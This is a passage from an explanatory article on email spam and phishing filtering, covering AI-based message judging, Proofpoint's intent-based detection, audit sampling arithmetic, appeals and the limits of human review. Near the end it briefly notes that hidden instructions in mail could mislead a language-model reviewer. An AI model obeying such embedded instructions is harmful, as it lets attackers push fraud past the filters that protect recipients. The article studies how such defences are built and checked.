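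Customers can also send suspicious messages to Microsoft itself. Microsoft says that its human graders' verdicts override those of its automated systems and help train its models. According to a Microsoft notice reproduced by PUPUWEB, language models will judge more of these messages in place of manual review, with people still involved to ensure accuracy. Microsoft had listed this change as launched by February 2026. Bono's trial tested the agent that companies use, so it didn't measure the accuracy of this second system.

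### Proofpoint's case for judging intent

The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026) covers Proofpoint's claim that language models remove many of the signs email filters have long relied on. These signs come from attackers saving effort, and include awkward language, reused templates and requests that don't fit the conversation. A model can, for instance, fit a reply to an existing thread. Proofpoint, which sells email filters, therefore argues that filters should judge a message by what the sender wants the reader to do, rather than by whether it looks unusual.

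In its main example, one attacker wrote to more than 30 real estate agents at the same company. Each message came from a different account and asked about a different property, but every conversation ended with a request to join a video meeting. One invitation contained a genuine google.com link that redirected the reader to an unrelated site.

The example supports Proofpoint's point about wording, but the campaign left other evidence. The link led somewhere unexpected, and one enquiry arrived at 2:58 a.m., followed by an invitation 13 minutes later. More importantly, over 30 conversations at one company ended with the same request, which a filter could detect by comparing them. Intent is hard to judge from a single message because real buyers ask for meetings too. Proofpoint chose this campaign to illustrate its approach, so the example doesn't show how often judging intent would catch fraud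 or block a real customer.

### Reviewing every message and auditing a sample

People can't check everything that a large filter does. At ten seconds each, the 100 million phishing attempts that Gmail blocks in a day would take

100,000,000 × 10 seconds = about 278,000 hours

or about 35,000 eight-hour shifts, every day. An audit requires far less work because the sample doesn't have to grow with the amount of mail. If reviewers examine 30,000 randomly chosen legitimate messages and find that the filter misfiled none of them, the false positive rate is below 0.01 percent with 95 percent confidence. At ten seconds each, that takes about 83 hours.

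The provider doesn't know in advance which messages are legitimate, so reviewers have to label spam too. In Hotmail's 2007 votes, 42 percent of the messages were legitimate. At that rate, reviewers would have to label about 72,000 messages, both blocked and delivered, to find 30,000 legitimate ones, which would take 200 hours.

An audit that finds mistakes is useful too. If Gmail's false positive rate were still the 0.05 percent that Google reported in 2015, about 15 of every 30,000 legitimate messages would be wrongly marked as spam. To detect that a new filter had twice that rate, the provider would need about 47,000 legitimate messages for each of the two filters, old and new. This figure comes from the formula used earlier to compare spam messages by their sales.

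The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every mistake. If they notice only a share *d* of the filter's mistakes in a sample of *n* legitimate messages, but report none, the upper limit on the false positive rate becomes roughly

3 / (*n* × *d*)

In Bono's trial, analysts who saw the agent's verdict missed 46 percent of the malicious emails it had wrongly marked harmless. If reviewers who saw a filter's verdicts missed the same share of its false positives, *d* would be 0.54 and the limit would rise from 0.01 to 0.019 percent. Hiding the verdicts would make the audit more reliable at no extra cost.

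### Campaigns, appeals and policy

People can also judge whole campaigns instead of single messages. If the 100 million phishing attempts belonged to 10,000 campaigns and a reviewer spent ten minutes on each campaign, the work would take 208 shifts a day instead of 35,000. Software has to group the messages first, and grouping by wording works badly if a language model rewrites every copy. The software can still use other evidence, such as a shared link or the request that connected the messages to the real estate agents.

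Appeals can reveal false positives that a small audit misses, such as a mistake that affects only one company, but only if somebody notices that a message is missing. Microsoft now lets customers' administrators dispute its verdict on a submitted message within its security software. Previously, they had to use separate support channels.

Senders might notice a filter's mistakes, but providers tell them little. According to Microsoft's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the owner of a sending server can see a colour that summarises how Outlook.com's filter judged its mail. Green means that the filter called less than 10 percent of it spam, red means more than 90 percent, and yellow means anything in between. A legitimate business could see green even if the filter called 9 percent of its mail spam. Microsoft avoids giving more detail because doing so might help spammers. The same secrecy makes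 it hard for outsiders to check providers' accounts of their filters.

Other decisions are matters of policy. Labels can show that half of a newsletter's recipients want it and half call it spam, but people still have to decide whether to deliver it. They also have to decide how much suspicious mail to deliver so that the provider can find false positives.

### Where human review fails

A random audit reveals little about rare fraud. If one message in 100,000 is a targeted fraud, a sample of 30,000 has about a one in four chance of containing any. To show with 95 percent confidence that a filter catches at least 99 percent of these frauds, the provider would need about 300 examples, and the filter would have to catch them all. Finding that many would mean labelling about 30 million random messages, which would take about 10,400 eight-hour shifts at ten seconds per message.

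The provider could reduce the work by sampling messages that are more likely to be fraudulent. Suppose 1 percent of messages mention a change of payment details, and these include 90 percent of the frauds. Reviewers could then find 300 frauds by reading about 333,000 of these messages, which would take around 930 hours, but they would learn nothing about the other 10 percent of frauds.

Ten seconds is also too short to recognise a convincing fraudulent invoice, and even 30 minutes may not be enough if the email contains no technical clues. The recipient can phone the supplier to check, but a reviewer at the email provider normally can't. For a company about to send a large payment to a new account, that call costs little compared with the average loss from business email compromise, which was $123,000 per complaint in 2025, according to FBI figures reported by The Hacker News.

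Privacy rules limit what reviewers can read. Microsoft's graders see anonymised information about a message, with some details replaced by codes. If those details include the sender's domain, a grader can't spot one that differs from a real supplier's by one letter. For American government customers, Microsoft doesn't use human graders, because the data isn't allowed to leave the organisation. The Spam Fighters program asks volunteers only about their own messages, so they don't see other people's mail, although Microsoft says it may review the contents of messages they vote on.

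Human labels can also arrive too late. GASA's *From Search to Messaging* notes that phishing sites often appear and disappear within hours. A reviewer who opens a reported link the next day may find nothing there. A language model can review reports much faster, although hidden instructions in the mail could mislead it.

In a patent filing, Microsoft suggests holding uncertain messages until volunteers have voted on similar ones. This allows time to collect labels, but it also delays legitimate mail. It also requires someone else to receive a similar message, which may not happen if the attacker writes a separate one for each victim.
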